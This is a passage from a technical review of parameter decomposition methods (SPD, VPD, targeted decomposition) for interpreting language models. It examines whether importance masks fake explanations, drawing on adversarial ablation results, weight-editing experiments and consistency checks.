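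Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. To check the result, they removed the directions of a few subcomponents from the original model's weights. Removing two that were active on "obe" and "Bryant" made "basketball" much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. This is useful evidence against invented computation, because the edited model runs without an importance network or masks. The evidence covers only the subcomponents they removed, out of 96 active ones.

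The frequency penalty is meant to stop a single subcomponent from implementing more than one circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this fault in real decompositions, and they illustrate it with a theoretical model that packs 64 circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits form groups of eight that share the same neurons at one end. The eight matrices in a group add up to another rank-one matrix, so eight subcomponents can replace 64 without increasing the ordinary importance penalty.

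In their experience, setting the frequency penalty too low still tends to produce fewer subcomponents with too many roles. When they had a language model label the subcomponents, they told it that positive and negative activations might correspond to two separate roles.

This fault can occur without routing. The importance network may correctly score the combined subcomponent as necessary on a given input, but it is a mistake to read that single score as evidence of a single mechanism.

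When Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set the importance penalty too high in SPD's 50-neuron toy model, the outgoing matrix split spuriously into roughly one subcomponent for each of the 100 inputs. Many of these subcomponents also had small importances for other inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) traced most of this to the negative masks that SPD allowed. The function that limited the scores had a slope of 0.01 below zero, so a raw score of −10 became a mask of −0.1. A negative mask subtracts a subcomponent instead of removing it, which gives the masks an extra way to adjust the output. VPD sets the mask to zero when the score is negative but still lets the training signal through, so a subcomponent that has switched off can recover.

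Of the observed faults, this one most resembles routing, because giving the masks a little more freedom changed which subcomponents training found. However, Bushnaq and colleagues did not show that the importance networks were using negative masks to compute anything. The reconstruction error was also high, whereas a successful code would have kept it low.

If the importance penalty is too strong in VPD, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the output poorly. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe this penalty as one of the most sensitive settings, and it often needs adjusting for a new model. Collapse is easy to notice because the reconstruction error rises, whereas successful routing would keep that error low.

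### Looking for routing directly

Double roles, spurious splitting and collapse occurred in training runs. The lookup table, the eight-direction trick and the mask that encodes the next token are constructions. They prove that certain losses permit a false explanation, but they can't show how often training produces one when those losses are combined with random and adversarial masks.

No published experiment appears to test directly whether VPD's importance network computes part of the answer, but there is some indirect evidence. If the answer depended on the exact mask, restoring unimportant subcomponents at random should make the output worse. In VPD's language model, it instead lowered the average next-token loss from 2.99, with the importances as masks, to 2.84. The target model's loss was 2.71. The subcomponents that the mask removes evidently make small contributions that improve the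 prediction. This is good evidence against a fragile code like the eight-direction trick. Because VPD trains on random masks, any remaining code would have to survive random restoration, and this result doesn't rule out such a code.

Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* provides another indirect result. Mayner took 20 published toy decompositions, 15 from SPD and five from VPD, and grouped subcomponents whose importances tended to be high on the same inputs. The groups matched the mechanisms identified from the parameters with an average score of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. For VPD alone, the average was 0.97 after Mayner excluded ten matrices that failed a quality check.

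The importances in these toy models therefore follow a structure that is also visible in the subcomponents' weights. But the subcomponents and the importance network were trained together, so they could agree because they adapted to each other.

A more direct test would repeat SPD's copying-layer experiment with a much stronger importance network. A transformer that reads the whole model's activations, as VPD's does, would have far more opportunity to use the eight-direction trick than SPD's tiny networks had. Varying the transformer's size while keeping the target model and the losses fixed would show whether extra capacity changes which subcomponents training finds.

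## Random and adversarial ablation as a defence

SPD and VPD are designed to keep the importance network from passing answers through its masks. They count parts as unimportant only if the output stays the same when those parts are on, off or anywhere in between, in every combination. The importance network then can't rely on any part being absent.

### The any-combination requirement

For each subcomponent $c$ with importance $g_c$, the mask is $g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$, where $r_c$ sets how far an unimportant part is restored. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) require that

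$$f(x\mid m(r))\approx f(x)\quad\text{for every } r\in[0,1]^n$$

where $f(x)$ is the target model's output and $f(x\mid m(r))$ is the output under the mask. If every $r_c$ is 0, this is the plain mask. If every $r_c$ is 1, all the parts are fully on and the model has its original weights again. The requirement covers these two settings and everything between them, including settings that restore some parts and leave others out.

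In a linear layer, this means that restoring all the unimportant parts must give the same output as restoring all but one of them, so each unimportant part must contribute nothing on that input.

Unlike REAL-X's purely random masks, these masks still depend on the input, so they can carry information about the answer. But a removed part can't serve as an "off" signal if it may be restored.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) also want the requirement so that explanations can be combined. If one text needs the parts in set $S_1$ and another needs those in $S_2$, a model with both sets switched on should still give the right output for both texts. Otherwise, as with the lookup table, explanations of single texts can't be combined into an explanation of the model.

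### A false decomposition of one weight

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3, and the only inputs are 1 and −1. A false decomposition has one component of 3 that is important only for the input 1, another of 3 that is important only for −1, and a remainder of −3 that is never important. The three add up to the true weight, and each input needs only one of them.

On the input 1, the unimportant parts are the second 3 and the −3. If their strengths are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the output is $3+3r_1-3r_2$, and the correct output is 3.

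| Test on the input 1 | Output of the false decomposition | Its squared error | Squared error of a single component of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all unimportant parts | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore them at random strengths | Anything from 0 to 6 | 1.5 on average | 0 |
| Restore them in the worst combination | 0 or 6 | 9 | 0 |

The 1.5 is $9\times\tfrac16$, because the squared difference between two independent draws from 0 to 1 averages one sixth. An honest decomposition has a single component of 3 that is important for both inputs. It also needs one part per input, and it passes all three tests.

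Raising the importance scores wouldn't rescue the false decomposition. The second 3 and the −3 cancel, so both would have to count as important. Each input would then need three parts instead of one, and the importance penalty would triple. Switching on the parts that either input needs also exposes the fault, because the output is then 3 + 3 = 6.

### Why random masks can miss a flaw

Random masks would be enough to reject this decomposition, but they are much weaker when a flaw is spread over many parts. Suppose $n$ unimportant parts each contribute $+c$ or $-c$ to the output, with equally many of each. Removing them all changes nothing, because they cancel. Restoring them at random, or in the worst combination, gives squared errors of

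$$\text{random, on average: }\frac{nc^2}{12}\qquad\qquad\text{worst case: }\Big(\frac{nc}{2}\Big)^2$$

The worst case keeps every positive part and removes every negative one. With two parts of size 3, the formulas give a random average of 1.5 and a worst case of 9, as in the table. With 1,000 parts of size 0.006, the worst case is still 9, but the random average falls to 0.003.

Random sampling would eventually find the worst combination, but only after a very large number of draws. Even with 20 unimportant parts, the chance that one draw sets every part's mask within 0.1 of its most harmful value is 10⁻²⁰. Because the requirement covers all combinations and random masks test only the average case, VPD adds an optimizer that searches for harmful combinations.

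### VPD's adversary

The adversary adjusts the restoring strengths between 0 and 1 to increase the KL divergence between the masked model and the target model. It can also restore the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. It can't alter a subcomponent with an importance of 1.

VPD keeps one set of strengths throughout training and updates it three times per training step, because starting a new search for every batch would take a lot of compute. The set contains a separate strength for every subcomponent at each of the batch's 32,768 positions, about 1.3 billion numbers. Each batch contains new texts, and an update typically changes a strength by at most about 0.01. A strength therefore needs dozens of batches to go from 0 to 1, which makes it hard for the adversary to exploit the peculiarities of one text.

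Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) warn that this shortcut might trap the adversary in a poor set of strengths during training, which would make the adversarial loss look low without meaning much. When testing, they start a fresh adversary on each batch, give it more steps and make it use the same strengths for every text in the batch.

At the end of training, the KL divergence was 0.24 under random masks and 0.57 under the persistent adversary. A fresh adversary with 20 steps reached 0.83 on a test batch. The persistent adversary therefore seems weaker than the fresh one. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the training losses mask only a random selection of the 24 matrices at each step.

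### What the adversary adds

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) trained a control decomposition with the same settings but no adversarial loss, then compared the two decompositions at different restoring strengths. The adversarial loss greatly improved next-token prediction, most of all at low strengths.

A plausible reason for this pattern is that random masks almost never turn most of the unimportant parts down at once, because thousands of independent random strengths nearly always average close to one half. A decomposition trained only on such masks can come to depend on what those parts contribute at half strength. The adversary can remove that contribution by turning them all down.

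The same researchers found a more vivid case when they looked for the subcomponents behind a single prediction. Given "The princess lost", the target model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". They froze the subcomponents and searched for the smallest set that still predicted "her", either with or without an adversary:

| How they searched | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" under the plain mask | Under random masks | Under attack |
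|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mask only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random masks and an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

A search with random masks alone kept 14 subcomponents, and its result also fell below 0.0005 under attack. The set of six is easy to interpret, with four subcomponents carrying the information that a princess is female and two responding to the verb "lost". It predicts "her" better than the target model does and survives random restoration, but it leaves out the parts that hold back competing predictions. It can omit them because the plain mask has already switched the competitors off.

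This means that the six subcomponents are a small part of the computation. They aren't necessarily the wrong ones, since they also appear to carry the strongest pathways in the larger set. The set of 150 isn't fully convincing either. It raises the probability of "her" to 1.000, far above the target model's 0.586, and the search that produced it used a four-step adversary, so a longer attack might do more damage.

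Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) also checked the adversary against the target model on another prompt, "< u , v", where the model has to close the angle bracket and gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. When they removed certain attention subcomponents in the second layer from the target model, the probability fell to 0.015. They then removed the same subcomponents from the set they had found for this prediction. The probability stayed at about 1.000 under the plain mask but fell to 0.021 under attack, close to the target model's 0.015. This is only one example, but it is good evidence that the adversary can reveal real dependencies that a plain mask hides.

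### How well the decomposition holds up

The next table gives VPD's next-token loss for its language model under different masks, all without the leftover piece. The last column shows how much of its training the target model needed to reach the same loss.

| Mask | Next-token loss | Share of the target model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, no mask | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
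| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero, fully on | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5, fully on | 3.02 | 8% |

For most purposes, the losses are less bad than the last column suggests, because a model improves very slowly late in training. The difference between a loss of 2.71 and 2.72 alone accounts for 18% of the training. Still, the parts with nonzero importance reproduce a model noticeably weaker than the original.

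The results under attack are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) ran the fresh adversary for different numbers of steps on 128 texts of 512 tokens each:

| Steps of attack | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore far worse than uniform guessing, because it confidently predicts tokens to which the target model gives very low probability. The adversary achieves this by adjusting only parts that the importance network has scored as at least partly dispensable.

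This decomposition fails the any-combination requirement, taken literally. The output is close to the target model's when all the unimportant parts are on and fairly close when they are all off, but some mixtures in between make it badly wrong. The false one-weight decomposition shows the same pattern: its output is right at both ends but off by up to 3 in the middle. However, a good decomposition could show this pattern too.

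### Why full robustness may be too strict

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) argue against requiring complete robustness to adversarial ablation. In theoretical models of superposition, a layer contains more circuits than neurons, and only a few circuits are in use on any input. Each idle circuit adds a little interference, some positive and some negative, so it mostly cancels and the model still works. An unrestricted adversary can remove every idle circuit with negative interference and keep the positive ones, and the total interference may then be large enough to change the output.

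By the formulas above, a thousand idle circuits that each add or subtract 0.006 produce the same squared error as the spread-out flaw, averaging 0.003 under random masks and reaching 9 in the worst case. The size of the worst error on a single text therefore can't distinguish a false decomposition from a correct one with harmless interference.

This is why the testing adversary has to use the same strengths for every text. If interference is random, a circuit that pushes the output up on one text is as likely to push it down on the next. Over 128 texts, a typical circuit might push up on 68 and down on 60, or the reverse. An adversary trying to push all the outputs in one direction can exploit only the difference of 8 texts, about 6% of the total, so the average error falls from 3 to about 0.2. The error from a systematic flaw does not shrink in this way. In the one-weight example, restoring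 both components of 3 and removing the −3 doubles the output for both inputs.

By this reasoning, sharing the strengths should have removed most of the harmless interference from the published test, but the KL divergence still reached 40.2. This makes it doubtful that random interference explains the whole result. It still could, because the calculation assumes independent contributions that add up, while a real model passes its errors through several nonlinear layers, and interference in a trained model may be similar across texts. But the argument for tolerating some failures doesn't show that these failures are harmless. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they expect that much higher robustness is possible.

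They also favour leniency because VPD tests rank-one subcomponents separately, although several of them may form a single mechanism. If two subcomponents always work together, the adversary can still remove just one, which nobody who treats them as a unit would do. Grouping the subcomponents during training would let the adversary turn each group up or down as a whole. Whether this matters much in practice is still unclear.

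Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) suggest that how much robustness is enough depends on what people want to do with the decomposition. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that matter only for biology to erase a model's knowledge of the subject. The edited model should then behave normally on other texts. This edit is very unlikely to match a combination of ablations that took an optimizer hundreds of steps to find, and it might still be useful even if it caused trouble on a handful of texts.

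This is a sensible standard for editing, but a weaker basis for trusting the importance scores. People choose edits without trying to exploit the decomposition's faults, whereas the importance network and the subcomponents are trained together for 400,000 steps to lower the loss. Joint training can find and use a rare combination that no editor would hit by accident.

### Whether the tolerance leaves room for a code

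A made-up code shows what the different tests can rule out. The model scores 50 possible answers, and adding 1 to a score multiplies that answer's odds by about 2.7. The code has 100 parts for each answer, each of which raises that answer's score by 0.1. When the importance network infers that the answer is "Paris", it gives the 100 Paris parts an importance of 1 and all other parts 0.

Under the plain mask, Paris leads every other answer by 10 points and has a probability of 99.8%. Turning every part on raises all 50 scores by 10, which doesn't change the probabilities, so the code has no effect when the model runs with its full weights. A remainder that lowers all the scores equally can make the parts add up to the true weights, also without changing the probabilities.

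Random masks restore the other answers' parts at about half strength. Paris then leads by about 5 points, and its probability is still about 75%, even without the model's real computation. If the target model gives Paris 99.8%, the KL divergence is about 0.28. VPD's decomposition had a KL divergence of 0.24 under random masks, so an error of that size can't rule out a code that supplies the entire answer.

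The adversary does better because it can restore all the code's parts and remove the model's real ones, which leaves all 50 answers tied at 2% each and gives a KL divergence of 3.9. The same setting works on every text, so sharing the strengths across texts doesn't weaken the attack. It should also be easy to find, because restoring any wrong answer's parts increases the error. A 20-step attack on VPD's decomposition reached a KL divergence of only 0.83, which is reasonable evidence that no code this crude supplies most of the model's answers. The larger errors after 80 steps or more don't prove the opposite, since they could come from many other faults.

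A code that supplies only part of the answer is much harder to exclude. Suppose the target model gives Paris 60% and Lyon 40%, and the code contributes 1 point of Paris's score. If the adversary restores the matching part for Lyon, the probability of Paris falls to about 36%. The KL divergence is only 0.12, even though the code had multiplied the odds of Paris by 2.7. Accepting a divergence of 0.83 as robust enough would therefore also allow contributions like this one on many texts at once.

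A fixed number of attack steps is therefore a poor standard for ruling out routing. A more informative test would find a harmful combination of parts on one batch and apply it to new texts. Interference that is random from text to text should mostly cancel on the new batch, while a code whose parts have the same meaning everywhere would fail again. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) also propose directing the adversary towards combinations of parts that other texts in the batch need. This would test the condition that lets explanations be combined. It would also target codes directly, because the parts that stand for one text's answer are the ones that should do damage on another.

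## Tests of finished decompositions

VPD's training rewards low error under random and adversarial masks, so low error under those masks is only weak evidence that the importance network identifies which components matter instead of routing the computation itself. Tests that use a finished decomposition in ways that training did not reward give better evidence. The most informative tests leave out the importance network, because it then can't pass information through the masks.

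### Layers that offset each other's errors

Transcoders, the sparse substitutes for a model's layers, show how jointly trained parts can adapt to each other. A transcoder usually learns to copy the output of one feedforward layer. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) also trained transcoders to match the language model's final output, as VPD does. The substitutes for different layers could then offset one another's errors. For example, if two layers should each add 5 to a number, substitutes that add 8 and 2 give the right total only when both are in place.

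To look for such offsets, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the transcoders in three settings. In the first, each substitute receives the original model's activations. In the second, it receives activations that contain the errors of earlier substitutes. The third replaces only one layer at a time. A substitute that copies its layer accurately should do about equally well in all three. The table shows how much the replacements raised the next-token loss above the original model's 2.71.

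| Method | Increase in its training setting | Increase in a different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 across all three settings | 0.32 to 0.42 across all three settings |

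The transcoders with an increase of only 0.18 did worst when the setting changed, which was not evident from their training loss. VPD was much more stable, though the best transcoders beat it in the setting they were trained for.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's stability partly to its training, which masks a random selection of matrices at each step and so covers many mixtures of original and decomposed layers. The change of setting therefore departed less from VPD's training than from the transcoders'. The result is good evidence that VPD's layers don't rely on offsetting each other's errors. But the importance network chose VPD's subcomponents in every setting, so the result can't show whether that network and the subcomponents share a code.

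Another check compares the activations inside the model. If a decomposition skips one of the target model's steps, the activations after that step should be wrong even when the final output is right. VPD's losses don't include these activations. Under random masks, their mean squared error was 0.41, fairly close to the 0.33 achieved by a version of VPD that was also trained to reduce it. The error rose to 0.85 when the importances were used as masks, where a code would be strongest. Those masks remove more of the model, so some increase is expected, and the higher error doesn't show that VPD skips steps.

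### Adding more subcomponents

The eight-direction trick works better with more directions, so a decomposition that relies on it should use any spare subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, twice and four times the usual number of subcomponents. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and the reconstruction error and the number needed per input hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their extra features.

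This is strong evidence against routing that splits a mechanism into ever narrower pieces, but weaker evidence against codes that need only a few extra parts, like the pair of cancelling weights that turned a copying layer into an absolute value. The experiment varied only the number of available subcomponents, so it does not show whether a larger importance network would change the result.

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for splitting by comparing the output vectors of small and large decompositions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Of the features in a small set of transcoders, 57.0% had more than one match in a set eight times as large. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% between the smallest and largest versions. This comparison is less convincing than the flat count, because VPD's vectors vary so much between runs that many probably have no match above 0.5.

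### Repeating the training

To measure that variation, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD five times with different random seeds. For each vector in one run, they found the most similar vector in another and averaged these best similarities:

| What they compared | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD output vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD input vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 | 0.01 |
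| Single-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
| Single-layer transcoders trained on their own layer's output | 0.81 | – |

Whole subcomponents match less well than their vectors because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output vectors. For example, vector similarities of 0.48 and 0.52 give a matrix similarity of about 0.25.

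Separate runs of VPD agree far more than chance would predict, but a typical subcomponent in one run has no close counterpart in another. One possible reason is that many combinations of layers can produce the same final output, whereas a transcoder trained to copy its own layer has a fixed target. Training transcoders on the final output instead made them about as inconsistent across runs as VPD.

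Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Neural networks can often do the same computation in many ways, and the researchers suggest that a range of decompositions might be equally faithful. If so, an importance score describes the target model only relative to one way of dividing it up.

Runs can also differ for harmless reasons, several of which Vigouroux and Sharkey list. A mechanism of rank two or more can be divided into rank-one pieces in many ways, as in SPD's copying layers. The query and key matrices of an attention layer, which together determine where the model attends, can change together and stay compatible with each other. Adversarial ablation should discourage this, since a masked key matrix must still work with the original query matrix, but Vigouroux and Sharkey saw signs of it anyway. Training may also stop before a run has settled. A comment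 under Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement of VPD points out that the method would struggle to separate circuits in one layer if every token used all of them.

Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't prove routing. Runs with the same losses could also all learn the same shortcut, so high agreement wouldn't rule routing out.

### Fitting importance to one prompt

When searching for the subcomponents behind "her" in "The princess lost her crown", Bushnaq and colleagues optimised the importance of each frozen subcomponent at each position directly, rather than taking it from the importance network. They started from the network's scores and considered only subcomponents it had scored above zero on that prompt.

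These searches are given the answer, because they optimise the probability of the word "her", whereas an importance network would have to infer it. They can therefore select masks that favour "her" even if the target model gives it a much lower probability. This is why the set of 150 subcomponents made "her" almost certain. Freezing the subcomponents prevents them from adapting to the masks, but the masks can still add to the answer.

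The adversary in these searches was also weaker than usual. Bushnaq and colleagues had only one prompt, so they couldn't make it share its ablations across many texts. Instead, they let it attack only the subcomponents the network had scored above zero, and they set the others at random. Even this restricted adversary revealed flaws in the set of six subcomponents found without it.

The same six subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.895 after "The lady lost" under the plain mask, but 0.275 under random masks. For "The prince lost", a search with the adversary kept 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the princess set at the same positions. This overlap is reassuring because the two prompts should need much of the same computation. A search without the adversary again kept six.

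When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with the six subcomponents from the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". They suggest that male pronouns may be the model's default. But the search had chosen those six for producing "his", so they might produce it for any prompt. Removing one attention subcomponent from the target model changed its top prediction for the princess from "her" to "his", which is better support for their suggestion.

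Similar removals tested the explanation for the closing bracket after "< u , v":

| What was removed from the target model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| One feedforward subcomponent in the last layer | 0.158 |
| One feedforward subcomponent in the third layer | 0.243 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| The third layer's attention output subcomponents in the explanation | 0.02 |

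After the last of these removals, the probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer reliably predicted the right kind. These tests don't use the masks, so a code in the masks can't explain the results.

Even a large effect doesn't show what a subcomponent does. Removing one attention subcomponent in the last layer ruined the bracket prediction, while removing the others in that layer's explanation only lowered it to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations, which many later parts depend on.

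In their announcement of VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues say the gap between the small and large explanations casts doubt on subnetworks found without adversarial ablation. In the paper, they extend this doubt to much of the research on finding such subnetworks.

### Editing the weights

A similar test edits a subcomponent in the target model, changing what it does instead of deleting it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output vector with one that raises the score of the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as ":o".

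Bushnaq and colleagues compared this manual edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. At the same success rate, LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed the rest of the data more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on both measures. They call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

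The edit is useful evidence about routing, even though LoRA often performed better. Most colons aren't part of an emoticon, and with no importance network to switch the subcomponent off at those colons, its own input vector has to distinguish them from emoticon colons. If the importance network had been making that distinction, the edited model would also have written "o" after ordinary colons. The edit discards the original output vector, so it doesn't test that vector.

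*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon post from Goodfire, reports an edit of the same model that changes a single number. The edit rescales one subcomponent, labelled as responding to German, to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. It needed about four German tokens to reduce German prediction to the level of uniform guessing, compared with 32 for LoRA. The post acknowledges that this comparison favours the edit, because the decomposition had already been trained on plenty of German.

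The effects on other languages are more informative. Although the training objective only required preserving English, the edit left French and Spanish almost unharmed. LoRA damaged both, even when restricted to the matrix that contains the German subcomponent. An earlier attempt that rescaled 16 subcomponents, most of them labelled as responding to foreign languages in general, also damaged the other languages. The labels therefore predicted much of what each edit would do. But the single-subcomponent edit also damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent didn't respond only to German.

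The edit worked best when the subcomponent's strength was negative. VPD trains only with strengths between 0 and 1, so the training loss did not directly reward this result.

### Swapping two memorised completions

Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a stricter test with *targeted parameter decomposition*, which isolates only the parts of a model that process chosen texts. Their main example used two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd".

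The simplest approach is to run an ordinary decomposition on those two prompts alone, much as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* did with its sentences about Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. But two prompts produce only a few of the activations a model can have, so the subcomponents have to work for those activations and can behave arbitrarily on others. In a toy model with five input features, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the first matrix using inputs that contained only the second feature, and the result was right for that feature but arbitrary for the other four.

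Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of text:

1. On the chosen texts, the important subcomponents must reproduce the output while an adversary weakens everything else, including whatever part of the original weights the subcomponents leave out.
2. On ordinary text, that leftover part stays fully on, and the subcomponents vary at random within the limits set by their importances.

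The importance penalty applies to both streams, so mechanisms that only ordinary text needs move into the unpenalized leftover part, and the remaining subcomponents learn to interfere as little as possible with other text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied both versions to a 12-layer language model. The simple version reproduced the two prompts correctly, but removing any of its subcomponents badly disturbed the output on other text. The targeted version found 248 subcomponents, some specific to one prompt. Removing the prompt-specific ones erased the chosen completion and barely changed the output on other text, with a KL divergence below 0.01. Accurate reconstruction of the two prompts therefore did not show whether a decomposition was safe to edit.

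They then tried to make the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". They picked two subcomponents from an attention matrix, one specific to each prompt, and exchanged their output vectors. They did the same with a pair from a feedforward matrix. As predicted, the edited models swapped the two completions, including within longer pieces of code. On most tokens of ordinary text, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1. They tried only these two pairs, so they didn't select the successes from a larger number of attempts.

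The swap tests both halves of a subcomponent, because it works only if the input vectors distinguish the prompts and the output vectors encode the right completions. If an importance network had been distinguishing the prompts instead, the swap would not have worked in a model without masks. For these four subcomponents, the swap is the best available evidence against routing.

However, the importance network in this experiment had a single hidden layer of 512 units, so the result doesn't show how subcomponents turn out when trained jointly with a network as capable as VPD's. The task was also easy, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge, because the model only had to recall short memorised sequences.

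A second experiment, with a small transformer as the importance network, extracted the parts of VPD's four-layer target model that process CSS, the language for styling web pages. Targeted decomposition found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the compute needed for the full decomposition. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing individual subcomponents like this worsened the model's predictions on CSS and left them unchanged on other languages. The target model's own activations must therefore distinguish these contexts. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked these examples by hand from a shortlist, so the examples don't show how many of the 1,638 subcomponents are this specific.

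They also checked whether the decompositions were consistent with each other. In the four-layer model, a joint decomposition of the two import prompts used 77 subcomponents. Of these, 69 closely matched a subcomponent found by decomposing each prompt separately: 18 were specific to "numpy", 19 to "pandas", and 32 were shared. But the same prompts activate at least 1,708 subcomponents in VPD's full decomposition. Subcomponents that always act together on two prompts can merge into one, so the number of parts in an explanation depends heavily on the texts used to find it.

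### An independent test on larger models

The editing tests so far come from researchers who work on parameter decomposition at Goodfire or with its staff. Cao and colleagues, who are independent of that group, got much worse results when they trained VPD on one matrix in each of three larger models.

Their editing test used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the matrix's output into features. For a chosen feature, they removed the subcomponents estimated to affect it most and measured how much it changed compared with the other features. They then divided this by the result of removing the same number of random subcomponents, so a score of 1 is no better than random:

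| Model | VPD: intruder test (chance is 20%) | VPD: editing score | New method: editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

Bushnaq and colleagues found VPD competitive with layer-trained transcoders on their own four-layer model, provided they ignored importances below 0.1. They used the intruder test, in which a language model picks out the odd text example. Cao and colleagues tried the same threshold, but VPD still scored close to chance on the two larger models.

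Cao and colleagues compared VPD with their own method, and some of their choices may have put VPD at a disadvantage. The editing test measures changes in the matrix's own output. Their method is trained to reproduce that output, while VPD is trained on the final output. However, when they added a loss on the matrix's output to VPD, its editing scores were still only 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. They also used the same importance penalty for all three models, although VPD's developers say it often needs adjusting for a new model. They report that adjusting the penalty automatically during training did not change their conclusions.

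These results are good reason to doubt that VPD already works on larger models, but they don't show why it failed. If the masks had performed the important computation, removing the chosen subcomponents from the weights might well be no better than removing random ones, but ordinary unsuccessful training would produce the same result.

### Mechanisms that the decomposition misses

An edit can confirm that a subcomponent matters, but not that the decomposition includes everything that matters. The importance penalty encourages training to leave out duplicates. Suppose two layers can each raise the right answer's score by 10 points over 15 alternatives. One layer alone gives the answer a probability of 99.93%. Keeping the second improves the output so little that the penalty can lead training to drop it.

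A decomposition that keeps only one of two redundant modules can pass every ablation test, including adversarial ones. Retraining a network without one feature can also miss that feature's role if other features can replace it.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this by building a toy model with two attention layers and training it to copy a number to the next position. During training, they randomly switched off one layer or the other, so each had to learn the whole task by itself. A final matrix had no duplicate and was always needed.

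To look for missed duplicates, they removed each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from a reduced model that contained only the important subcomponents. If the decomposition missed a duplicate, the removal should do little damage in the full model, where the duplicate can take over, but clear damage in the reduced one. They looked for subcomponents whose removal increased KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced model.

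In the toy model, many attention subcomponents showed this pattern, so the decomposition had missed their duplicates. The "numpy" and "pandas" decomposition appeared complete, while the CSS decomposition showed early signs of the same fault. The test works only when the duplicate compensates almost completely, so it can assess only a small fraction of subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that full decompositions have the same unsolved problem. They add that it could undermine attempts to make a model forget a fact, because erasing the copy the decomposition found would leave the other working.
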